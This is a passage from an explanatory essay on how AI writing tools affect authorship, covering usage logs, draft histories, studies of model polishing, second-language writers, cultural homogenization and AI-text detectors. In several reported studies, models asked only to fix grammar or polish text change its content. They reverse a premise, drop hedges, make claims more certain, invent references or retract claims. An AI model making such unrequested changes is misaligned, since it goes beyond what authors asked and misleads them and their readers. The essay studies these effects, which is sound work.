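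The outside researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can misclassify conversations and that such errors are hard to catch. The finding that people usually adapt the output is especially vulnerable to these errors, because much of the adapting would happen after a user copies the text into another program. Claude can see that a user asked for a change, but it usually can't see the version the user finally sent.

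Douglas has since worked with such data himself as a co-author of *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude conversations. His caution is a reason to check what each category contains before relying on a percentage. The data are still worth using, since nobody else has records of requests on this scale.

### Keystrokes, drafts and students' prompts

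A chat log doesn't show what happens to a text after the chat ends, but a process record follows the text to its final version. A draft history stores successive versions of a document. A keystroke log is more detailed and records the time of every key press, deletion and paste. With either type of record, a researcher can start from a sample of finished texts and doesn't have to estimate the number of texts from the number of chat messages.

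Suppose the imaginary legislator's draft history shows an empty document at 2:10, a 1,400-word speech at 2:11, and the same speech with three words changed when she sends it to the printer at 2:15. She can't have composed the speech in that document. She didn't read it all carefully there either, because that would take almost six minutes at a normal reading speed of about 240 words a minute. She may have read it first in the chat window, which only the chat log would show. But if the log shows that the model produced the speech at 2:10, she hardly had time to weigh it anywhere before printing it.

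Evidence that an author weighed a text is usually less conclusive than evidence that she did not. If the legislator deletes two of four objections and rewrites a third after opening the bill, she is almost certainly exercising judgment. But if she leaves all four in place, she may have accepted them without checking, or checked each one and found nothing to change. Editing intensity, the fraction of words that an edit removes or replaces, is also an unreliable measure of judgment when researchers apply it to a human's revision of a model's draft. An author who replaces every "pivotal" with "important" alters more words than one who inserts a single "not", even though the "not" reverses a claim.

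A long keystroke log doesn't prove that the author composed the text, because someone copying a chatbot's answer from another screen could also type steadily for an hour. A careful analyst can often distinguish the two, since people who are composing tend to pause, delete and jump back to earlier paragraphs, while people who are copying tend to move from the first word to the last. But an author who knows what the analyst is looking for can add pauses and false starts. Process records are therefore more trustworthy when the author had no reason to expect an inspection, and outsiders find those records the hardest to obtain.

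Students are the easiest group to study in this way, because teachers can set the task and ask for the prompts. *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays* (Jelson, Manesh and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that the effect of these tools on writing depends on how students use them, which is still largely unknown. Prompts can help show this. "Fix the grammar in this paragraph" delegates the wording, "give me three reasons why" delegates the argument, and "which side should I take?" delegates the stance. Unlike the categories in the ChatGPT study, these requests correspond directly to what the writer gives up.

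A prompt shows only what a student requested. She might ask for three reasons, dislike them all and think of a better one, and the final essay would show that she used none of the model's. Or she might ask only for grammar corrections to an argument she took from another chatbot. To establish where the content came from, a researcher needs the prompts, the model's answers and the drafts, and needs to know that no conversations are missing.

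Results from students may not apply to other writers. Students write partly to show that they can make an argument, and in a study they know that someone will look at their prompts. Both are reasons to rely less on AI, and neither applies to a press officer with four announcements to finish by noon. An MP with 500 emails a week has an even stronger incentive to accept a plausible draft, but he also has years of experience with his constituents' questions, so he may be able to judge in ten seconds a reply that a student would need an hour to check.

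## Whether polishing changes meaning, stance and certainty

In usage records, a request to polish a paragraph counts as editing, but the model may change more than the wording. Researchers have tested this by comparing texts before and after a model edits them. Some conclude that even light edits change the author's meaning, while others conclude that the meaning stays the same.

### Essays written with a chatbot

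Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, report two experiments and an analysis of peer reviews. For the first experiment, they recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without a model and gave the other 55 a chatbot, GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked.

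The share of essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher among heavy users of the chatbot than in the group without one. This is a relative increase, so if 40% of the unaided essays were neutral, for example, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would have been. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice.

Abdulhai and colleagues randomized access to the chatbot, but participants decided how much to use it. The researchers counted people as light users if they said the chatbot had generated less than 40% of the essay and the chat transcript confirmed this. There were 28 light users and 27 heavy users. People with no firm view about money and happiness may have been more inclined to let the chatbot write, and they might have written neutral essays without it.

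Comparing all 55 people who had the chatbot with all 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. Suppose again that 40% of the unaided essays were neutral. If the chatbot changed nobody's stance and undecided people were just more likely to use it heavily, about 40% of the 55 essays, or 22, should also be neutral. Heavy users would account for 18 of these, leaving only 4 among the 28 light users. If light users were instead neutral about as often as people without a chatbot, the chatbot probably did change the stance of some essays.

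The published transcripts show that heavy users delegated different things. One asked for ideas, then for an introduction arguing that people need money for basic needs but can't find true happiness through money alone. The essay was balanced because the participant had asked for a balanced thesis, though possibly after reading the chatbot's suggestions. Another participant left the stance to the chatbot. They entered the essay question, requested an "objective" paragraph and a "subjective" one, and then typed "Now reach a conclusion."

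Both essays also state that income above about $75,000 a year doesn't increase life satisfaction, and attribute this to a 2010 study by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton. That study found that day-to-day emotional well-being plateaued, but people's evaluation of their lives kept rising with income. The rules barred participants from looking anything up, so they put their names to a claim they couldn't check.

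Light use didn't always mean that a participant delegated little. One light user asked the chatbot how money leads to happiness and how it eases stress, then wrote an essay in their own words around several of the reasons it gave, so some of the argument came from the model. Abdulhai and colleagues found that light users' essays resembled unaided ones overall. This suggests that light use changed their style and range little, but it doesn't show who thought of the reasons.

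### Five instructions for 86 essays

The second experiment tests the more cautious practice of writing a text first and asking a model only to edit it. Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had written a draft, received an expert's comments and revised the draft. The researchers gave the same drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with and without the expert's comments, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

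They used five instructions, which they call general revision, minimal edits, grammar, expansion and completion. The name "minimal edits" is misleading, because the prompt was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which allows a model to replace every sentence. When the models had the expert's comments, Claude's word frequencies moved further from the original under this instruction than under general revision.

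The researchers measured changes in meaning with embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a list of several hundred numbers and is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Each list represents an essay as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the points differ most, so that researchers can plot them on a flat chart. An arrow from the draft to the revision shows how far the essay moved and in which direction.

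The arrows for the students' revisions were short and pointed in many directions, while those for the models' revisions were longer and mostly pointed the same way, into a region that contained no human essays. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the models pulled different people's arguments toward a shared position.

Some of that movement is probably a change of style, because embeddings also reflect vocabulary and formality. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and added many adjectives, which made personal essays read more like policy papers. Essays that became formal in the same way could move in the same direction even if their conclusions stayed the same.

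The distances also varied greatly with the instruction. With one embedding model, grammar edits by Gemini and GPT moved the essays by 0.039 and 0.051, while the "minimal" rewrites moved them by 0.24 to 0.35. With another embedding model, grammar edits moved the essays by 0.010 to 0.013 when the editing model was given only the draft, and about three times as far when it was also given the expert's comments. Those comments concerned claims and evidence as well as wording, so following them could require changing the content. Abdulhai and colleagues state that even grammar edits significantly altered meaning. The edited sentences are better evidence for this than the distances, which are weak support on their own.

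### A grammar edit that reversed a premise

One student concluded that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Asked to revise for grammar, Claude reversed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America was not ready.

The student's premise was that the benefits were no greater than the drawbacks, but Claude changed it to the claim that the drawbacks are no greater than the benefits. Both can be true only if the two are exactly equal. The new premise is a reason to think America *is* ready, so the argument no longer supports its conclusion.

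In the same passage, Claude also deleted "perhaps", which made the conclusion firmer. It added that America would be unready only until it could introduce the cars efficiently, which turned an objection into advice about timing. It also added that tension would last until production costs fell, a claim that may have come from the expert's comments. None of these three changes corrected a grammatical error.

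In a less conspicuous example, a student thought self-driving cars would be "more of a hindrance to society than a help". GPT-5 mini's grammar edit changed this to say they were *likely* to be a hindrance *in the near term*, and included a recommendation to continue testing the technology. The student's own revision left the original ending almost untouched and added a paragraph about hackers. By word count, the student may have changed more of the essay's content than a light edit would, but the student chose those changes.

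Reversing the premise could easily leave the embedding almost unchanged, since the two versions share a topic and most of their vocabulary. The measure can therefore exaggerate changes in style and fail to reflect changes in argument. Abdulhai and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate the problem, so they show that a grammar edit can alter an argument, but not how often this happens.

Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, studied some of the same student essays, along with other argumentative texts, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They asked older open models to improve the texts and applied 57 measures of vocabulary, sentence structure, meaning and persuasiveness. The longer texts became shorter and more neutral in tone, and the researchers concluded that the meaning did not change.

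However, Llama 3.1, the model Huber and Niklaus examined most closely, reduced the number of premises the software counted in each of the self-driving car essays by about five to nine, while the number of claims hardly changed. Many of those premises may have survived, because Llama often merged sentences and the software gave each sentence only one label. But when Huber and Niklaus read a sample themselves, they found that Llama had invented extra references in essays that already contained some. Invented references change the support for a claim, even when the claim and the tone stay the same.

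Neither team asked the students whether the edited essays still expressed what they meant. That would be a more direct test than any of the 57 measures or the embeddings.

### What readers can still recover

In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) studied what a reader can still learn about the writer after a model has polished a message. Their test suite, MEZZO, uses tweets, online comments and other short texts that people had already rated for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and distress. They polished these texts with four small open-weight models, then used a separate model, which they had trained on unpolished text, to estimate the original ratings from the polished versions.

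Their main measure, retention, is the correlation between the reader's estimates and the human ratings after polishing, divided by the same correlation before polishing. For toxicity, the correlation fell from 0.830 on the original messages to 0.345 after Llama 3.1 8B polished them, so retention was 42%. For sentiment (whether a message is positive, negative or neutral) and topic, retention was at least 98% with all four models.

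The loss depended heavily on the model and the request, as the table shows for two of the models.

| Request | Model | Words changed | Toxicity retained | Politeness retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix only the grammar | Qwen3 14B | 3% | 100% | 99% |
| Fix only the grammar | Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 98% | 99% |
| Polish, but preserve the tone | Qwen3 14B | 2% | 100% | 99% |
| Polish, but preserve the tone | Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 64% | 74% |
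| Polish | Qwen3 14B | 10% | 94% | 97% |
| Polish | Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 42% | 67% |
| Make more professional | Qwen3 14B | 29% | 60% | 81% |
| Make more professional | Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 28% | 42% |

Across all conditions, for each additional 10% of the words changed, retention fell by 9.7 points for toxicity and 7.8 for politeness, but by less than one point for irony, empathy, sentiment or topic. A light editor such as Qwen3 14B, which changed 10% of the words, therefore lost almost nothing.

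How much toxicity a message retains also depends on which words a model changes. For comparison, Chen and Chen translated the messages into German and back, which changed 21% of the words. At a loss of 9.7 points for each tenth of the words changed, toxicity retention should have fallen by about 20 points, but it fell by only 8. Translation software isn't designed to clean up messages, whereas Llama removed profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it and repeated punctuation from 84% of those that had it.

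Chen and Chen distinguish two kinds of loss. In a shift, the model makes every message sound less hostile by the same amount, so a reader who learns this can correct for it. In a collapse, a mildly dismissive message and a furious one come out as nearly the same sentence, so no reader can tell which was which. To separate the two, they retrained their reader on polished messages. The correlation for toxicity rose from 0.345 to 0.533, which closed 39% of the gap to the original 0.830. They attribute the remaining gap mainly to collapse, although a more capable reader might recover some of it.

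Someone who asks a model to polish an angry message may want it to sound calmer, so losing the anger isn't necessarily delegated judgment. But the calmer tone can still affect how readers respond. In a simulation where half the writers polished their messages, ranking by toxicity identified 73% of the most hostile writers who hadn't used a model, but only 6% of those who had. A regulator who sorts complaints by how upset the customers seem could similarly overlook upset customers who used a model.

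The high scores for topic and sentiment don't rule out changes in meaning. In one of Chen and Chen's examples, the writer predicts that "some drunk moron will start another one soon". Llama changes this to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs", which keeps the topic but drops the claim that a drunk person will cause the incident. Claude's reversal of the premise about self-driving cars would also preserve the topic, and possibly the sentiment.

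Retention also doesn't reflect changes that affect all messages equally, because it depends on how the messages rank against one another. Llama made the calmest messages sound considerably more distressed and the most distressed ones somewhat more so, yet retention for distress was 86%. If a model moved every author's stance on self-driving cars the same distance toward approval, retention would be 100%. Abdulhai and colleagues report this kind of shared shift, so the two studies are compatible.

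### Hedges that disappear and hedges that appear

Hedges are a better test of whether editing preserves judgment, because writers judge the evidence when they choose how firmly to state a claim. If an edit changes "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia", a doctor may start treatment instead of ordering another scan.

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, then used another model to judge which version sounded more certain. Paraphrasing changed the apparent certainty of 38% to 64% of the scientific sentences and 24% to 38% of the radiology sentences. Most models raised certainty at least 1.5 times as often as they lowered it. Larger versions were not consistently better at preserving the original certainty.

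People often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain, and these percentages count even slight differences. But the judging model's ratings matched the human consensus better than the average rater's did, so the overall tendency is probably real.

Repeated edits can make the problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With scientific sentences, most of the change came with the first paraphrase. An author who keeps asking for a smoother version may therefore lose hedges that survived the first edit, and would find the loss harder to notice if they compared each version only with the previous one.

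Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested heavier rewriting. They had three models summarize 1,200 clinical documents for other clinicians and rewrite them in plain language for patients. Among the findings that remained, the models kept the original level of certainty only 34% to 46% of the time. They turned 38% to 45% into definite statements and made only about 2% more tentative. Two of the researchers checked the software used to identify the original findings and hedges, and found it was correct about 82% of the time. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but errors of this size would not easily produce such a lopsided result.

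Telling the models to preserve uncertain statements raised the share they kept by 7 to 19 percentage points, to at most 63%. Failure to recognize hedges explains at most part of the loss, since Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right level of certainty out of five 78% of the time when Du and colleagues asked it to classify phrases. BERTScore, a standard similarity score based on embeddings, stayed at around 82% whether the models preserved many hedges or few, so a hospital that checked its patient letters with this score would not notice the missing hedges.

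Newer models can make the opposite change. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, gave 12 models paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. When they asked only for polishing, none of the models added qualifications that the source didn't support. When they asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the original claims and retracted another 8%. Asking for scientific accuracy without mentioning reviewers produced most of this effect.

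The retractions were more frequent when a model wrote a critical review of the paragraph before revising it. After one such round, three GPT versions had retracted 11% to 25% of the claims, compared with about 1% for Claude Opus 5.5. In one case, the authors had claimed that their network had better stability properties, and the revision had them write "we therefore do not claim" that it did.

Many of these changes were improvements. Two doctoral students checked a sample of GPT-6 Astra's revisions against the full papers. Of the 48 claims both thought it had changed, they agreed that 28 changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. Most of the retractions they examined corrected overstatements or unproven explanations. The qualifications the models added were less useful, and both students judged 36 of the 60 they checked redundant. In a test with four readers, the revised paragraphs were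 harder to read and made the authors seem less sure of their conclusions.

Liao and colleagues mainly count added doubts and weakened claims, so their results do not show that polishing preserves hedges. A model could score well on both measures while deleting every "may" in the original. Even when instructed to polish, the models softened 3% to 11% of the claims.

### Which changes an author has judged

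An author who wants to hand over only the wording should make a narrow request. Chen and Chen told models to fix grammar, spelling and punctuation and change nothing else, and the models changed 3% to 6% of the words. Abdulhai and colleagues asked for a revision "for grammar", often including an expert's comments on the content, and the revisions contained new claims. The two studies used different models and texts, but the instructions probably explain much of the difference in results.

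Broader requests leave the model to decide what needs changing. When asked to "make this more professional", it must decide which remarks are unprofessional, and one of them may be the author's main complaint. When asked to "make this hold up under review", it must decide which claims are too strong. The person asking may see either request as a matter of style. OpenAI's count of editing requests includes both kinds, along with simple proofreading, so some of the people counted as editing their own text have also let ChatGPT decide part of the content.

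Whether authors have delegated judgment depends on what they do with the edited text. To judge a change, an author has to notice it and have some grounds for accepting or rejecting it. If a model changes 3% of a 1,000-word text and marks its changes, the author has 30 words to check. If it changes 36% without marking the changes, the author has to look for a missing "perhaps" among 360 altered words, and nothing in the new version shows where it was.

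Writers who know the subject catch some of these changes. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) analyzes medical notes that software drafted and clinicians then corrected. In the passages they rewrote, the clinicians removed 6,990 hedges and added 10,381. They added hedges to 4,803 passages that had none, and removed every hedge from 3,135 others. Because they adjusted certainty in both directions, they seem to have been judging individual statements. But the counts cover only what they changed, so they don't show whether a clinician who left an overconfident sentence alone agreed with it or skipped over it.

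Someone can also accept a model's change and still make the judgment herself. Suppose a researcher sees that a model has withdrawn her claim about stability. If she goes back to her results, finds that they don't support the claim and keeps the change, she has judged the evidence herself. If she keeps it because it sounds rigorous and might please a reviewer, she has let the model decide what her experiment showed. The published paragraph would be the same in both cases.

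Asking writers whether they are happy with the result won't distinguish these cases. In the essay study, heavy chatbot users were about as satisfied with their essays as people who wrote without a chatbot, but felt the essays were less in their own voice.

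## Translation, second-language writers and cultural voice

People who write in a second language have the strongest case that they use AI only for editing. Suppose a chemist in Osaka spends two years establishing that a catalyst breaks down above 80°C. She discusses the result with her group and writes the paper in Japanese, then has a model translate it into English. Every sentence in the published version comes from the model, and a detector might flag all of it. But she had decided what to claim, what evidence supported it and what doubts remained before she used the model. The same is true of a bank customer who works out in Spanish what the bank did wrong, then has a model put her complaint to a regulator into English. Without the model, she might have paid a translator, asked her daughter to help or given up.

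### What fluent English is worth

Second-language writers have good reason to want help. *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* reports survey results for researchers who had published one English-language paper. Among non-native speakers, 38% of those from countries with moderate English proficiency and 36% of those from countries with low proficiency said a journal had rejected their work because of the English, compared with 14% of native speakers. These are self-reports, and some researchers may blame the English for a rejection that had other causes.

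Reviewers' behavior supports the same conclusion. Lepp and Smith (2025), in *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, analyzed about 76,000 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference, between 2018 and 2024. Reviewers didn't see the authors' names. Even so, papers with more authors in countries whose students usually need an English test to enter an American university received lower scores and more complaints about clarity, after adjusting for the reviewers' other comments. The papers may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. Politzer-Ahles and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment that presented the same scientific content in standard and nonstandard English. They found some evidence that the nonstandard version received lower ratings, which Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, describe as preliminary.

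Lepp and Smith found that this disadvantage shrank only slightly after ChatGPT's release, although the tool should have removed much of it. For most groups the change was not statistically significant; authors in China were the exception. One possible reason, based on interviews with 14 conference participants, is that some reviewers now treat ChatGPT's style as a sign that the author isn't a native speaker, and trust the paper less. One of these reviewers, who called the situation "damned if you do", noticed that she had also distrusted papers with grammatical errors.

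Fluent prose is also becoming a less reliable sign of good research. Mathijs De Vaan, who led a study of scientists' use of LLMs, told the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) that poor writing used to go with poorer research. AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) reports that the relationship reverses among papers written with LLMs, with polished, complex writing often accompanying work that reviewers reject.

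### Who uses models to write in English

*Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing*, by Lin William Cong and Wu Zhu, covers more than 627,000 papers and finds that non-native authors use language models more. The researchers trained their classifiers to recognize text that ChatGPT had revised, so the study is better evidence of who used ChatGPT than of what they used it for.

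The pattern also holds within biomedicine. *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) applied the mixture method to over two million papers. Between 2021 and 2024, the estimated share of AI-generated sentences rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in papers from non-English-speaking countries, and from 5.7% to 17.1% in those from English-speaking countries. The increase tended to be larger in countries with lower English proficiency. The average share rose by 10.2 percentage points in China and 3.5 in the Netherlands, which ranks first in the world for English as a second language.

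Dutch writers use models much less than Chinese writers do. Editing easily explains this gap, because a Dutch biologist gains less from having her English corrected. If people used models only to avoid thinking, there would be no obvious reason for it. The editing explanation also fits Lepp and Smith's interviews, in which most people described turning to ChatGPT at the very end, when the paper was already written and the deadline was days away.

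Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?*, a study of 5.65 million papers from non-English-speaking countries. After 2022, papers with AI-associated words in the title or abstract moved closer to American scientific writing. The effect was strongest for teams that had no foreign co-authors and came from countries whose languages are least like English. These teams presumably had the fewest fluent colleagues to ask. But the researchers measured closeness with embeddings, so some of the movement could be a change in subject matter.

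However, the need for English can't explain the whole increase. In Liu and colleagues' data, the share rose by 15.5 points in non-English-speaking countries and 11.4 points in English-speaking ones. If language accounted only for that gap, it would explain about a quarter of the larger rise. It probably explains more, because the researchers classified papers by where their authors worked, and many scientists in Boston or London also write in a second language. But use also grew faster among corresponding authors who were junior or less cited, and among authors who had previously published AI research. Those groups may have been under more pressure to publish, or more comfortable with the tools.

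A writer who struggles with English also has more to gain from delegating the content. If the Osaka chemist takes three days to write a discussion section in English and a native speaker takes one, asking a model to draft it from the results table saves her three times as much time. So although higher use among second-language writers makes it more likely that a given text was translated or polished, a model may still have drafted the content. A Japanese draft with an earlier date would be much better evidence of translation.

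### Suggestions that come before the sentence

This help may weaken the writer's own voice. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had always lived in the country where they were born. Each person wrote four short texts in English. Three were about a favorite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth asked their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o whenever they paused, while the others wrote without suggestions.

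The Indian participants relied on the suggestions more. On average, 53% of the characters in their texts came from GPT-4o, compared with 42% for the Americans. Suggestions also made the two groups' texts more alike, raising the average similarity of their embeddings from 0.48 to 0.54. The Indians' writing shifted toward the Americans' unaided writing more than the Americans' shifted toward theirs, although both shifts were small.

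Part of the change was in wording alone. Agarwal and colleagues trained a classifier to identify a writer's country. On the leave requests, which contain few cultural references, its accuracy fell from 83% without AI suggestions to 60% with them. Always guessing "India" would have scored 55%. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to be the reason, because the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts for Indians and Americans. But the Indians' vocabulary became more varied, until it matched the Americans'.

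The evidence that suggestions changed people's choices is weaker. GPT-4o's first suggestion for a favorite food was always pizza or sushi. None of the 24 Indians who wrote alone chose sushi, and 3 of the 36 with suggestions did. But if three of the 60 would have chosen sushi anyway, random assignment would have put all three in the group with suggestions about one time in five. GPT-4o's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, yet the share who chose it hardly differed (12.5% without suggestions, 13.9% with them). Indian public figures made up 54% of the celebrities chosen without suggestions and 44% of those chosen with them, a difference of three or four people. The first celebrity GPT-4o suggested was almost always Western, and no Indian participant wrote about that person.

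The suggestions had a clearer effect on what people wrote about their choices. One participant who wrote alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and honoring cows. Another, who had suggestions, wrote about sweets, new clothes, gifts and happiness. A participant who wrote about biryani without suggestions specified the Malabar style, with nutmeg, served with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. One who had suggestions praised its "rich flavors and spices". Agarwal and colleagues picked these pairs as illustrations, and different people wrote each text, so they can't show what any one writer left out. They do suggest that GPT-4o often supplied supporting content, not just wording, while the writer kept the main answer. That is a much smaller contribution than the 53% figure implies.

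Autocomplete also differs from translation because its suggestions appear while the writer is still deciding what to say, and may take the place of a detail she would otherwise have thought of. The Osaka chemist gives her model a finished paper, so if the translation drops a cultural detail comparable to the goddess Laxmi, the original still contains it.

### Traces of a first language

Even fluent writers leave traces of their first language when they write in a second, and researchers can measure how many of those traces survive editing. In *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) used 450 essays by English learners, 50 from speakers of each of nine languages. After masking names, places and foreign words, they asked GPT-4o to identify each writer's first language from the original essay and from edited versions. The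 table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on each version and how far that version was from a human expert's minimal correction, as a percentage of words.

| Version of the essay | Distance from expert's correction | First language identified |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13% | 88.9% |
| Expert's minimal correction | – | 85.1% |
| Minimal correction by specialized software | 10% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to correct the grammar | 26% | 64.9% |
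| GPT-4o mini, asked to rewrite but keep meaning and tone | 54% | 28.7% |

Correcting the errors removed very little of the trace of the writer's first language, so most of it must come from other features of the writing. One Hindi speaker kept introducing points with "As we know", which Uluslu and colleagues connect with patterns in Indian English. The phrase is grammatical, and it remained after the software's minimal correction and GPT-4o mini's grammar edit. The rewrite used it less, and GPT-4o then guessed that the writer spoke Chinese.

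Accuracy after rewriting was still well above the 11% expected from guessing among nine languages. Uluslu and colleagues think that some of the remaining clues are cultural, such as anecdotes about a writer's own customs, which are hard to neutralize by rewriting. But the rewrite also changed the meaning of some sentences. The same Hindi speaker had written that most learners search for an online method of learning English, and GPT-4o mini changed this to say that most "turn to online methods", although someone can search for a method without finding one.

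### Earlier software and human translators

This flattening began before ChatGPT. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained two classifiers to identify authors' language backgrounds from the abstracts of language-technology papers. The more accurate one was right 73% of the time for papers published up to 2015, 65% for 2016 to 2022 and 63% for 2023 to 2025. Only the first drop was statistically significant, and it coincided with the arrival of neural machine translation, which made Google Translate's output much more fluent in 2016. Translation software may not be the whole cause, because the researchers inferred language background from names and institutions, and the papers' topics also changed over time.

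Utami and Sasano then had three language models revise the same abstracts, with instructions that ranged from proofreading lightly to fully improving fluency. The revisions removed more of the traces than a decade of change had. British authors lost theirs too and came out sounding American, even though they weren't working in a second language. The classifier recognized 56% of the oldest British abstracts before GPT-4o revised them and 11% afterwards, while the share of American abstracts it recognized rose slightly.

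Human translators flatten style too. Linguists call the result "translationese", and Utami and Sasano cite research showing that translated text is often simpler and more standardized than text originally written in the language. Editors and friends have a similar influence. Lepp and Smith open with the example of the French sociologist Bruno Latour. He acknowledged in *Science in Action* that he had relied heavily on friends to revise his English drafts, but few readers would conclude that his friends decided what he argued.

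Models differ from these helpers partly in scale. Each author's friends, like Latour's, had their own habits, whereas millions of writers now share a few models. A helper who knows the subject may also ask what a sentence means, and the author sometimes discovers while answering that it is wrong. Several of Lepp and Smith's interviewees said they get less of this help than they used to. One recalled that senior students and a supervisor used to rework the writing but now give only high-level comments and leave the paraphrasing and grammar to the author. Even if the model changes only the English, fewer people may have gone through the paper line by line before a reviewer sees it.

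### Losing a voice and keeping a judgment

An author can lose her voice and still keep her judgment. If the chemist's paper reads as though a Californian wrote it, but she would defend every claim in it, she has handed over only the wording. That may still be a loss to her, and to a literature in which everyone sounds alike, but science depends on human thought as much as before. If she instead accepted a chatbot's explanation without examining it and wrote it up in her own English, she would have handed over her judgment, even though the traces of Japanese in her prose would survive.

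Editing and delegated judgment are hardest to separate where style conveys part of the claim. "As we know" marks a point as common knowledge, and without it the writer seems to assert the point on her own authority. Hedges are a more serious case. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite research showing that second-language writers differ from native speakers in the range and precision with which they express certainty. A chemist writing in her second language may know exactly how sure she is and still not notice that the English version sounds more certain.

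She might even benefit from the mistake. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 conference papers in several styles, with instructions to leave the science unchanged, and gave the results to six AI reviewers. Making the English more or less like a native speaker's did not significantly change the scores. But all six reviewers scored the more confident version higher more often than the less confident one. For 21% of the papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted the confident version but not the hesitant one, while the reverse was true for 3%. The hesitant versions were unusually hesitant, with about nine times as many hedges as the originals. Still, an author who doesn't notice that a model removed a "may" can't count on an AI reviewer to object.

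The chemist has a complete draft in Japanese, which she reads perfectly. She can compare it with the English version, or have a second model translate the English back into Japanese, and look for claims that have changed. Many second-language writers draft in English instead, so their only record of what they meant is the halting English they gave the model to fix. Lepp and Smith's interviewees found it awkward, or even laughable, to write about computer science in any language but English.

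## Detecting how much of a text AI wrote or edited

An AI detector, like someone who reads only the English version of the Osaka chemist's paper, can't compare that version with her Japanese draft. Most detectors convert a text into one number and label the text AI-written if the number passes a threshold. The mixture estimator behind many prevalence figures can report that 20% of a corpus resembles model text, but a yes-or-no detector gives each document a single label. Neither "AI-written" nor "human-written" is accurate for the chemist's paper, wherever the threshold is set, because she decided on every claim and a model wrote every sentence.

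*EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of mixing human and AI text. If a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next, each word has one author, and a detector can look for the boundary. If a model paraphrases, polishes or translates a person's paragraph, there is no such boundary. Even if the model replaces every word with a synonym, the person's ideas remain in every sentence.

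### How yes-or-no detectors respond to polishing

Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, tested detectors on text that models had polished by varying amounts. They started with 300 blog posts, emails, news stories, game reviews, abstracts and speeches that people had written before LLMs were in wide use. They asked five models to polish each text to four degrees, from "extremely minor" to "major", and to edit a set share of its words, from 1% to 75%. After discarding versions whose meaning seemed to have drifted, they had about 14,700 texts. They tested 12 detectors on these, using thresholds chosen to separate purely human text from purely AI text.

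RoBERTa-large, a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognize text from its GPT-2 model, flagged 47.7% of texts with minor polishing and 52.0% of those with major polishing. A flag therefore raises the odds that the polishing was major rather than minor by only 9%. Fast-DetectGPT, a 2023 method that measures how predictable the wording is to a language model, flagged 10.1% of texts when the AI was asked to edit 1% of the words and 9.6% when it was asked to edit 75%.

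These detectors failed in different ways. RoBERTa-large flagged only 8% of the untouched human texts, so it responded strongly to polishing but hardly at all to the amount of polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 6% of the untouched texts, so it barely responded to polishing. The models that polished the texts did not always change the percentage of words requested. When Saha and Feizi asked GPT-4o to edit 75% of the words, its versions had an average edit distance of 0.38 from the originals, on a scale where 0 means identical. But the average was only 0.02 when they asked for 1%, so the two sets of texts still differed greatly in how much GPT-4o had changed them.

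Commercial detectors had trouble with light editing too. Pangram flagged none of the untouched texts but 43% of those with "extremely minor" edits by Llama 2 7B, and GPTZero flagged 65% of the edited texts. Llama 2 is a small, older model that probably changed more than the prompt requested, since only 196 of its 300 versions remained in the data. Pangram's threshold was also very low, 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even a faint sign of AI counted. Still, a student who had asked for little more than proofreading could easily have had an essay flagged.

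Newer detectors do better on the same texts. Thai and colleagues built EditLens to measure the extent of editing, and its scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the edit distance, compared with 0.62 for Pangram's older detector and 0.33 for Fast-DetectGPT.

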